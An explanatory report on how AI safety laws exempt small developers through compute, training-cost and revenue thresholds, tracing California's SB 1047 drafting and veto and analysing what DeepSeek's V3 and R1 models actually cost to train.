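# Small-developer exemptions in AI safety law and capable models trained cheaply

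## Why AI safety laws exempt small developers, and how they measure size

Frontier AI laws place safety duties on the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Which models qualify changes as developers train better ones, so legislatures have to tie the label to something they can count, and they have done so in different ways. The American state laws use the term "frontier model", President Biden's 2023 executive order uses "dual-use foundation model", and the European Union's AI Act uses "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". All three terms are aimed at roughly the same group, but Bullock and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* that they are not synonyms.

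These laws exempt developers from some or all of their duties if their training runs or revenue fall below a threshold. The exemption made obvious sense when only a very large firm could build a dangerous model. It became much harder to defend around the turn of 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released models close to the frontier after what looked like a modest training run.

### What the laws require

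*Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes and finds four duties in all of them: writing a safety framework, publishing it (often with redactions), assessing the risks of the developer's models, and taking measures against the risks found. The framework describes which severe harms the developer looks for, how it looks for them, and what it will do if a test result is bad. Much of this work consists of dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could materially help with something like a biological weapon or a major cyberattack.

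Most of the laws also require developers to report incidents. *California SB 53* (2025), the text of California's act published by AGORA, gives a developer fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Illinois went further in July 2026 with the first American law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

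These requirements do not amount to a licence. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI complains that no law in force requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. This seems true of California, where a large developer must follow its framework but chooses its own thresholds. It is less true of Europe, where the AI Act requires developers in its top tier to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

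### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Much of this compliance work costs about the same for a firm of thirty people as for one of three thousand, since both have to write the framework, run the tests, staff the reporting line and answer the auditor. If the work cost 2 million dollars a year (an invented figure), it would take 20% of revenue at a company with 10 million dollars in revenue, but 0.2% at a company with 1 billion. A start-up with no sales yet would have to pay the whole sum out of its investors' money.

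The cost is not perfectly fixed, because a large developer releases more models and has to test each one. But even if the large company's bill were five times higher, it would pay only 1% of its revenue. The weak point of the argument is the 2 million dollar figure. If compliance cost 100,000 dollars, the small company would also lose only 1% of its revenue, and most of the case for exempting it would disappear.

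In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy writer Dean Ball and the law scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan also argue that a high size threshold reduces the pressure toward a market of a few giant firms. They add that it keeps regulators, who have few technical staff, focused on the firms that matter most.

For a long time, exempting small developers also seemed safe. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University, notes that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a threshold at that level would automatically exempt smaller developers. If only large training runs produced dangerous models, and small developers couldn't afford those runs, they would have nothing dangerous to report. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) calls this the "pretraining paradigm" and raises the concern that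 it may be ending. California's legislators, similarly concerned, wrote in SB 53 that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but also that those companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risk and require another law.

### Training compute

Legislators have three main ways to measure size. The oldest is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled, as opposed to its speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP would take about ten thousand of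 these chips a year.

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff on this scale. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. California, New York and Illinois set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26, and apply the heavier duties only to firms with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

For many language models the count takes one line. The model reads its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer runs forward through the network to make a prediction, then backward to correct the parameters, the adjustable numbers in which the model stores what it has learned. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) and the backward pass about four. The European Commission (2025) accordingly gives this approximation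 in its guidelines on the AI Act:

$$C \approx 6 \cdot P \cdot D$$

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Take an invented model of 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \times 10^{13} = 3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is 30% of the European threshold and 3% of the American one. The Commission allows a 30% error in a developer's estimate, which would not bring this model near either threshold. The formula applies to dense models, which use every parameter to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only part of the network, so the formula should count only the parameters used for each token.

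The other method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission applies this to a language model whose developer reported 370,000 chip-hours on H100s (a later Nvidia generation). Assuming the chips achieved half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the Commission gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, the invented model needs about 1.7 million chip-hours. Assuming also that a chip rents for 2 dollars an hour, that run costs 3.4 million dollars, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about 112 million.

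Heim and Koessler support using training compute as a measure mostly for practical reasons. Developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders such as cloud providers can check it, and firms can't easily evade it because training with less compute generally produces a weaker model. Heim and Koessler also think compute tracks risk, but only roughly, and they want to use it as a first filter for deciding which developers get a closer look.

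A regulator cannot tell from a model's training compute how well the developer used it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training, meaning everything after the main run, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples or reinforcement learning, can add as much capability as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a gap that opened in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that does better the longer it computes before answering. Training totals don't include that computation because it happens after training.

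Rules also differ on which compute to count, so the same model can have two correct totals. Heim and Koessler wanted to count only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates that post-training takes 10 to 20% of the total, which weakens that reason. California counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The Commission counts those too, along with the compute a developer uses to generate private synthetic data. It leaves out failed experiments and, in distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), the compute used to train the stronger model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) argues that narrow counting rules let developers leave substantial parts of their work out of the total.

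### Training cost, revenue and research spending

As chips get cheaper, smaller firms can afford a fixed number of operations, so a compute threshold reaches more of them over time. A threshold of 100 million dollars in training cost avoids this problem because that remains a lot of money. The California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 used both tests together, 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars of compute. (The 112 million above suggests that the two thresholds were close to equal at 2025 prices.) But training cost is hard to define. A firm with its own data centre pays a different amount from a firm that rents, and the total depends on which expenses count, whether just the last successful run or also the experiments, staff and data behind it. Cheaper training also lets a small team build a strong model, and it puts that model further below a dollar threshold.

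A revenue test, such as the 500 million dollar threshold in the state laws, addresses the fixed-cost problem most directly because it measures a developer's ability to pay. Accountants also know how to check revenue. But the test doesn't measure anything about the model. A company with large investors and no product can have almost no revenue, and so can a developer that gives away an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

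Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a threshold based on research spending, and give $1 billion a year as an example. Rules based on revenue or research spending are both entity-based, meaning that they depend on features of the company rather than the model. Under such a rule, nobody has to decide what counts as a new model or how many operations went into training it, and a giant firm's small models are covered too. A company could try to avoid the rule by splitting its spending among subsidiaries, but this does not worry Ball and Ramakrishnan much, since courts and bank regulators have long experience with the tactic and California already adds affiliates' revenue together. They concede that an entity-based rule may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread to firms well behind the frontier, and they "do not have any very good answer" for what lies beyond it.

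### Small firm, cheap run, low compute

Small firms, cheap training runs and models with low training compute usually go together, but each can occur without the other two. People debating the exemption often treat all three as one thing, but a law that measures only one will not reliably identify the others. The three cases below are invented, and their compute costs all start from a price of $2 per chip-hour.

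| Case | Compute (line: 10^26 FLOP) | Compute cost (line: $100 million) | Revenue (line: $500 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small firm only:** a start-up with rich investors and no sales trains a very large model | Above: 2 × 10^26 | Above: about $225 million | Below: none |
| **Cheap run only:** a technology giant trains on new chips that do each operation at a quarter of the price | Above: 1.5 × 10^26 | Below: about $42 million | Above: billions |
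| **Low compute only:** a giant builds a small model and spends $150 million on expert-written training data | Below: 5 × 10^24 | Below: about $6 million, though $156 million with the data | Above: billions |

Under California's law, the start-up would have only the lighter duties, a basic transparency report and incident reporting, because its model is above the compute threshold but its revenue is below the revenue threshold. The 2024 bill would have exempted the large company with the cheap chips.

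OpenAI's o1-mini, released alongside o1, is a real example close to the low-compute case. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell outside that bill, though it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and came from one of the largest developers. It may not have been cheap to develop, since it grew out of the same expensive research as o1. DeepSeek, by contrast, seemed to combine low compute, low cost and a small developer, which probably explains why the debate so often fails to distinguish them.

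### Two ways to be wrong

A rule is under-inclusive if it leaves out dangerous models and over-inclusive if it covers models that are not dangerous. Raising a threshold reduces over-inclusion but increases under-inclusion, and lowering it does the opposite. Heim and Koessler observe that it is unclear which way a compute threshold should move. Better algorithms get more capability out of each operation, which is a reason to lower it, while cheaper chips bring weaker firms above it, which is a reason to raise it.

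As of May 2026, CSIS found three models above 10^26 FLOP and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26 in the tracker of Epoch AI, a research institute. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, also relies on Epoch but counts at least 30 above 10^25 by June 2025. The two counts are hard to reconcile, probably because outsiders are mostly estimating. Sexton also cites a projection of 239 models above 10^26 for 2030, which are unlikely to all be at that year's frontier.

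One of the two errors is also easier to correct than the other. A developer above the line runs its tests, and a regulator can relax the developer's duties if the tests show nothing alarming. Developers below the line don't have to test, so a dangerous model may look exactly like a harmless one until somebody misuses it. A capability-based trigger, under which duties begin when a model shows certain abilities, whatever it cost to train, would target the danger itself. But somebody would have to test small firms' models to find out whether the law applies, which brings back the fixed cost that the exemption was meant to avoid. Ball and Ramakrishnan also fear that developers would prefer not to look for those abilities.

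The dispute over small developers depends on two factual questions: whether current size thresholds exclude models that could do severe harm and, if so, how much covering those models would cost small firms.

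## 2023 to 2024: the first thresholds and California's vetoed bill

According to Pistillo and colleagues, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 set the first compute threshold in force anywhere. It required any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations to notify the federal government, report how it secured the model's parameters, and share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025. By then, a California state senator had based a bill on the same threshold.

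### Where 10^26 came from

The threshold of 10^26 FLOP was about ten times the training compute of the largest models of the time. Senator Scott Wiener, who borrowed it for California's SB 1047, gave his reasons in a statement printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). He said developers and outside auditors had tested models of about 10^25 FLOP and found warning signs but no hazardous capabilities. Nobody could rule out such capabilities in much larger models, so he wanted testing to begin at 10^26 FLOP. The threshold was a guess about the size beyond which nobody knew what models could do. There was no evidence that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, because nobody was known to have trained one that large.

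The guess rested on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its compute, training data and number of parameters. A language model's loss (the size of its prediction errors) falls smoothly as developers add compute, but its abilities improve less evenly. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Early versions scored close to zero at arithmetic, and then scores jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement until the model starts to get whole answers right. Pistillo and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate, since a half-right answer to a sum is useless. Either way, a regulator in 2023 could expect a model with ten times the compute to be better, but could not predict which abilities would improve.

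Researchers also knew that training compute was becoming a less reliable guide to performance. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given performance falls tenfold in about two and a half years, so by the spring of 2026 a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would perform roughly as well as one trained with 10^26 when Biden signed the order.

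The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the Canadian AI company Cohere, mentions this threshold. At two dollars per chip-hour, the rental price assumed earlier, a run of that size costs about 112,000 dollars, which many university laboratories could pay. In this one field, the government evidently did not accept low cost as a sign of safety, although most of the evidence on how dangerous narrow biological models are came later.

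### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler concede that risk estimates and capability tests track danger better than compute does, but object that both come too late, since a developer can test a model only once it exists. They therefore propose using compute only as a first filter to pick out a few models, then testing those models to determine what safeguards they need. Pistillo and colleagues also want a filter, along with a procedure for updating it, and they count it as an advantage that the filter would leave out small companies, universities and individual researchers.

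Sara Hooker, who then led the research group Cohere For AI, disputed the reasoning from compute to capability and from capability to risk. Cohere's paper summarises her case, though Cohere trains language models and so had a commercial interest in the outcome. She argued that developers can improve a model without a matching increase in compute by removing duplicates from its training text, fine-tuning it or training it on a stronger model's outputs. She also argued that a model's risk depends on its capability but also on what data it learned from, where people deploy it and how much safety work the developer has done.

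In the paper's most striking comparisons, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B. These comparisons are limited because they count parameters, while the laws count operations, which also depend on how much text a model is trained on. The better models are also newer, so the comparisons are good evidence that a fixed threshold becomes outdated, but much weaker evidence that compute was uninformative about the models of a given year. Cohere's recommendations are milder than its criticism. It suggests thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations, and other measures used instead of compute or alongside it.

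Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker that she had overlooked the purpose of a threshold. They argued that a first filter has to sort developers before anyone has run a test, and that no other measure available in 2024 could do that while sparing nearly all of them further work. This is a good answer to the charge of over-inclusion.

The two-stage approach does less to answer the criticism that thresholds miss models that should be covered, because models below the threshold never reach the second stage. Heim and Koessler leave those models to other kinds of regulation, which they expect to solve only part of the problem.

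### The capability clause

Wiener tried to close this gap in his first draft. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), as he introduced it on 7 February 2024, applied to "covered models", its term for frontier models. A model was covered if its developer used more than 10^26 operations "in 2024" to train it, if the developer could reasonably expect it to perform similarly on the benchmarks commonly used for state-of-the-art models, or if it fell below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark but was "of otherwise similar general capability". A cheaply trained model from a small firm could qualify under either of the last two criteria.

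The third route drew the most ridicule. ITIF's *California's Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts*, published by a Washington technology think tank the same month, called it "largely unintelligible" because the bill defined neither the threshold, the benchmark nor similar capability. ITIF's summary leaves out the second route, which makes the third somewhat easier to follow, but the complaint is fair. ITIF did not raise another problem, which is that a developer in 2024 would have had to compare its model with one that nobody had built. The comparison was with a model trained using 10^26 FLOP, and by Wiener's own account the largest models had used only about a tenth of that.

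Under the draft, a developer would have had to decide before training whether it could certify, under penalty of perjury, that the model would lack hazardous capabilities. ITIF objected that nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft made certification easier for developers behind the frontier. They could certify a model if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than one already certified, or than an uncovered model that plainly lacked such capabilities. Small firms would mostly have taken that route. It involved some paperwork and legal risk but was far less of a burden than a full testing programme, though they would still have needed to forecast their models' scores.

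By the Judiciary Committee's hearing on 2 April, Wiener had reworded the clause to cover any model trained with enough compute that it could be expected to match or beat, on common benchmarks, a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The committee still found this unclear and asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also called the definition both too broad and too narrow, arguing that smaller models could present much greater risks than large ones.

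### From capability to cost

In the amendments of 5 June 2024, Wiener replaced the capability clause with a cost test. To be covered, a new model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and 100 million dollars of compute at market prices. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, he was responding to worries that many models would soon pass 10^26 and that the capability clause would eventually catch smaller models. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted in July that a run of 10^26 operations cost about 100 million dollars, so on paper little had changed for new models.

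The capability clause, however, would have widened the bill's reach as algorithms improved, because less and less compute would match a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, while the cost line would have narrowed it as chips got cheaper. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), a blogger who supported the bill, made this point at once in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*. He cited a rough estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that a run of 10^26 operations might already cost only 70 million dollars. At that price, 100 million dollars buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, and any model below that would have been exempt. Mowshowitz expected little practical harm, because the largest models would soon cost far more than 100 million dollars and smaller ones could probably have claimed the exemption for trailing models anyway. This reasoning assumes that the most dangerous models are also the most expensive.

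A second committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, considered the gap but left it open. Its analysis for a hearing on 18 June, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), conceded that a model trained with 10^25 FLOP might one day be capable of critical harm. The committee's amendments allowed a new state agency to change the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the cost threshold, and a model had to exceed both to be covered. If 10^26 operations cost 100 million dollars or less, the agency could therefore only have narrowed the law. Lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would have covered no new models, because any model between 10^25 and 10^26 would have cost too little to qualify.

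Fine-tuned models needed a rule of their own. In the February draft, a modified copy of a covered model never counted as a new one, which alarmed people who release open-weight models, because they might answer for whatever strangers later built on them. The bill's later versions moved responsibility to whoever did enough further training:

| Version (2024) | New models covered | When a fine-tuned copy counts as new |
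|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Above 10^26 operations, or of similar performance or capability | Never |
| 5 June | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 25% of the original compute |
| 18 June | Same, with an adjustable compute line from 2027 | From 3 × 10^25 operations |
| Late August, final | Same | From 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million |

The Assembly committee doubted that developers could guarantee a model would stay safe after fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of its original compute. It compared a leaked figure for GPT-4's training text, 13 trillion tokens, with OpenAI's advice that 50 to 100 examples begin to change a model's behaviour. The committee estimated those examples at roughly 200,000 tokens, about one part in 65 million. The 10 million dollar threshold, which *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* describes as permanent, protected small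 firms that adapt other people's models, and no agency could lower it. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the fine-tuning rule applied only to copies of covered models. A firm that took a model below the main threshold and made it much more capable with modest further training would have stayed outside the bill.

### The veto

Both houses passed the bill by 29 August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. "Smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous," he wrote. He also criticized the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting and for applying strict standards to the most basic functions of a large system.

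Newsom cited no study or example to support his sentence about smaller models, and he did not name a type of model or a kind of harm. The claim closely resembles one the Chamber of Commerce coalition had made in April. Yet in the same message he rejected the bill because it was not informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, a standard his own prediction does not meet. The prediction was plausible, and he could have cited the executive order's threshold for biological models, which rested on a similar suspicion.

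Newsom could also have asked for the same remedy, a lower threshold for biological models, which SB 1047 lacked. That would have addressed his point about specialised models fairly directly. For general-purpose models, the legislature could have restored a better-drafted capability clause that required the agency to name the benchmarks and publish the reference scores each year. Or it could have let the agency designate individual models below the bill's threshold, as the European Union's AI Act already allowed the Commission to do. Newsom proposed none of these. All of them would have put duties on some small developers, and he also warned in his veto message against curtailing innovation, so it is unclear whether any wider bill would have satisfied him.

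The veto put no rules on smaller models either. According to Legal Dive, Wiener replied that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". A false sense of security is a real drawback of a partial rule, but it justifies having no rule only if it outweighs whatever the tests on large models would have caught, and Newsom did not try to show that. Regulating high-risk uses was an alternative, but Mowshowitz argued that nobody could enforce such limits on users, let alone on the systems themselves. His argument is most persuasive for open-weight models, which people can use out of the developer's sight.

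DeepSeek's general-purpose model upset the debate three months later. The only clause in SB 1047 that might have covered it had been removed in June.

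## December 2024 to 2025: what DeepSeek's models cost to train

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company that the hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in May 2023. In late December 2024 it released V3, a general-purpose language model. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model built on V3 that works through a problem at length before answering. Both models are open-weight. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was about as good as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading American models of 2024, and R1 came close to OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million. A week after R1 came out, Nvidia's share price fell about 17%.

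The $5.6 million figure is calculated correctly, but it is the price of renting chips for one successful training run. Many people mistook it for the price of building a model like V3 from scratch.

### What made V3 cheap to train

The largest saving in DeepSeek's V3 comes from its mixture-of-experts design, described in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). In nearly all of V3's 61 layers, one small network, called an expert, processes every token, while a routing step scores 256 others and picks the eight best suited to that token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, about 5.5%, on any one token. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta, uses about eleven times as many parameters per token, and V3's base model (the version before post-training) beat it on most of DeepSeek's tests.

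If routing sends most tokens to a few experts, the rest learn little and the chips that hold them stand idle. Earlier designs added a penalty for unbalanced routing to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a bonus to each expert's routing score. After every training step, the bonus goes down if the expert received too many tokens and up if it received too few. In a model with 229 billion parameters, replacing the penalty with the bonus raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 70.7% to 74.5%.

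Splitting a layer into experts also requires chips to exchange a lot of data, because DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight machines. It trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with American export rules. According to *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, the H800 computes as fast as the H100 but has slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek found that communication would have taken about as long as computation. Its engineers wrote a schedule that sends data for one batch while the chip computes on another, and they limited each token to experts on at most four machines.

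Low-precision arithmetic made the computation faster. Developers commonly train with numbers stored in 16 bits, but V3 does most of its multiplications in 8 bits, which in theory doubles the speed and also saves memory. An 8-bit number can take only a few values, so when a group of numbers is scaled together, one very large number can make the others round to nearly zero. DeepSeek scaled the numbers in small blocks, so an outlier affects only its own block, and kept the most sensitive steps in higher precision. In test runs of about a trillion tokens, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit version's. Patel and colleagues point out that leading American developers had been training in 8 bits for some time.

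Multi-token prediction lets a model learn more from the same text. A language model normally learns by predicting the next token. V3 also learned to predict the token after that, using an extra module that DeepSeek can discard after training. In the larger of DeepSeek's two comparisons, adding multi-token prediction raised the score on a coding benchmark from 44.5% to 53.7% but slightly lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

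Unlike the other techniques, compressed attention is credited by DeepSeek mainly with making V3 cheap to run. A language model stores a record of each token it has read and uses it to process later tokens. With V3's dimensions, a standard design would store about 33,000 numbers per token in every layer. V3 stores 576 and computes the rest when needed. This does little for the main training run, but it helps in reinforcement learning, where the model has to write millions of answers.

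These techniques affect the legal measures differently. The mixture of experts lowers the number of operations, so it lowers both training compute and cost. Low precision and the communication schedule lower only the cost, because they reduce the chip time per operation but not the number of operations. Multi-token prediction slightly raises the number of operations and is meant to produce a better model. Only the saving from the mixture of experts would count under a compute threshold.

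### The 5.6 million dollars and the 3.3 × 10^24 operations

DeepSeek reports that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours. Assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, it estimates the cost at $5.576 million. DeepSeek did not pay this amount in rent, since it mostly runs its own data centres.

DeepSeek's reported numbers are consistent with one another. At its stated rate of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, the 14.8 trillion tokens of the main run take 2.664 million chip-hours. That is 54 days on 2,048 chips, which matches DeepSeek's "less than two months". The other 124,000 chip-hours went into training on longer texts and post-training.

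For V3's main run, the Commission's formula gives:

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Anyone who downloads V3 can check its size, but outsiders can't verify how much text DeepSeek trained it on. Even so, reaching the European threshold of 10^25 would have taken about 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek reported. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general scaling formulas to a model of V3's size and estimates 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's own numbers. It puts the cost at only 2.9 million dollars because it assumes cheaper chip time.

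The Commission's other method, which starts from chip-hours, gives much less stable estimates for V3. If the H800s ran at half of their 16-bit peak speed, V3's training took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If they ran at half of their 8-bit peak speed, it took 9.9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold. The chips evidently ran at a lower share of their 8-bit peak, around a sixth if the formula above is right. But a regulator who knew only the number of chips and the dates could have placed V3 above or below the threshold.

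### How DeepSeek turned V3 into R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains how DeepSeek added reasoning to V3's base model through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers without showing it how to reach them. DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, coding and logic questions whose answers a program can check. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and the program rewarded an answer for being correct and for putting its reasoning where it was required.

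DeepSeek's training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each answer with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here r_i is the reward for answer i, and A_i measures how far that reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A_i is about +1.7 for each correct answer and −0.6 for each wrong one. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones, with limits on how much it can change in one step. The more common method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second model of about the same size to predict rewards. GRPO doesn't need that second model because it compares each answer with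 the group's average instead.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, generating about 5.3 million answers in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew much longer, and it began to check and correct its own work, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of doing so.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek trained R1 in more stages. It fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and applied reinforcement learning. It then collected about 800,000 examples, most of them correct answers sampled from the model at that stage, and fine-tuned again. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless replies. DeepSeek reports that R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME and o1 scored 79.2%, though o1 scored much higher on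 short factual questions.

DeepSeek's reported figures for the two models are:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
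| **Both models** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

The $294,000 for R1 covers only the work done on top of V3, not the full cost of building a reasoning model from scratch. That work took 5% of the combined chip-hours for V3 and R1, which falls between Heim and Koessler's 1% for fine-tuning and Ball and Ramakrishnan's 10 to 20% for post-training.

The first version of the R1 paper did not mention compute. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out to hide that it had more chips than people believed. The revised paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025, included the numbers above. If they are accurate, R1 needed only 512 chips for less than two weeks, and the suspicion was mistaken. But nobody outside DeepSeek has confirmed the chip-hours, and the table leaves out the pilot experiments that DeepSeek ran on a smaller model with older chips.

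### What the figures leave out

DeepSeek states directly below its cost table that the 5.6 million dollar figure for V3 excludes earlier research and ablation experiments, in which a developer changes one part of a model to see what that part contributes.

The report describes some of those experiments. DeepSeek trained eight comparison models, four small and four large, to test multi-token prediction and the routing bonus. The same formula as before gives a total of about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP for the eight models, or 11% of V3's main run. These are only the comparisons that DeepSeek published. Patel and colleagues say that compressed attention alone took a team several months to develop.

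DeepSeek also used an internal version of R1 to write the reasoning examples for V3's post-training, and an older model, V2.5, to write many of the others. This probably helps explain why V3's post-training took only 5,000 chip-hours, since the computation that produced the reasoning ability was used to train R1.

The figure does not include salaries, data collection or the purchase of chips either. Patel and colleagues give these estimates for the company:

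- about 150 employees, with reported offers of more than 1.3 million dollars to promising candidates;
- access to around 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s;
- about 1.6 billion dollars spent on servers and 944 million on operating them.

If the chip count is right, V3's training run used about 4% of the chips available to DeepSeek.

The evidence for these estimates is thin. For the chip count, Patel and colleagues refer readers to their firm's own model of the AI chip market, without explaining how they know what DeepSeek owns. Dario Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, valued the same 50,000 chips at about 1 billion dollars, but he relied on press reports of SemiAnalysis's count, so his figure does not independently confirm it. Only part of the sum should be attributed to V3, because DeepSeek shares the chips with High-Flyer,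 and the two use them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. The estimates still make it hard to believe that DeepSeek developed V3 for anything close to 5.6 million dollars.

### A break in the trend, or the expected fall in cost

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of R1's release, repeats a claim that V3 cost a fiftieth as much to train as comparable models. Those models would then have cost about $280 million each. If the claim were right, DeepSeek would have found a way to cut training costs that the American companies had missed.

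Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disputed this in his January 2025 essay. He wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's to train" and had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold each year. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the American models, which he thought was equivalent to a twofold difference in cost. On these assumptions, a model like V3 should have cost about an eighth as much as the American models of a year earlier. He concluded that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best and probably not even that".

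Amodei's conclusion depends on Sonnet's training cost and the yearly rate at which costs fall, and he pins down neither. If Sonnet cost 30 million dollars, V3 was about five times cheaper, which is less than the eightfold fall he expected. If it cost 50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper and slightly ahead of the trend. The fourfold yearly rate is his guess, and it includes better chips. Pistillo and colleagues cite a doubling every nine months, or about 2.5 times a year, which counts only better algorithms. At that rate, and with Amodei's allowance for V3 being weaker, V3 should have been about five times cheaper. So V3 may have beaten the trend, but by less than a factor of two.

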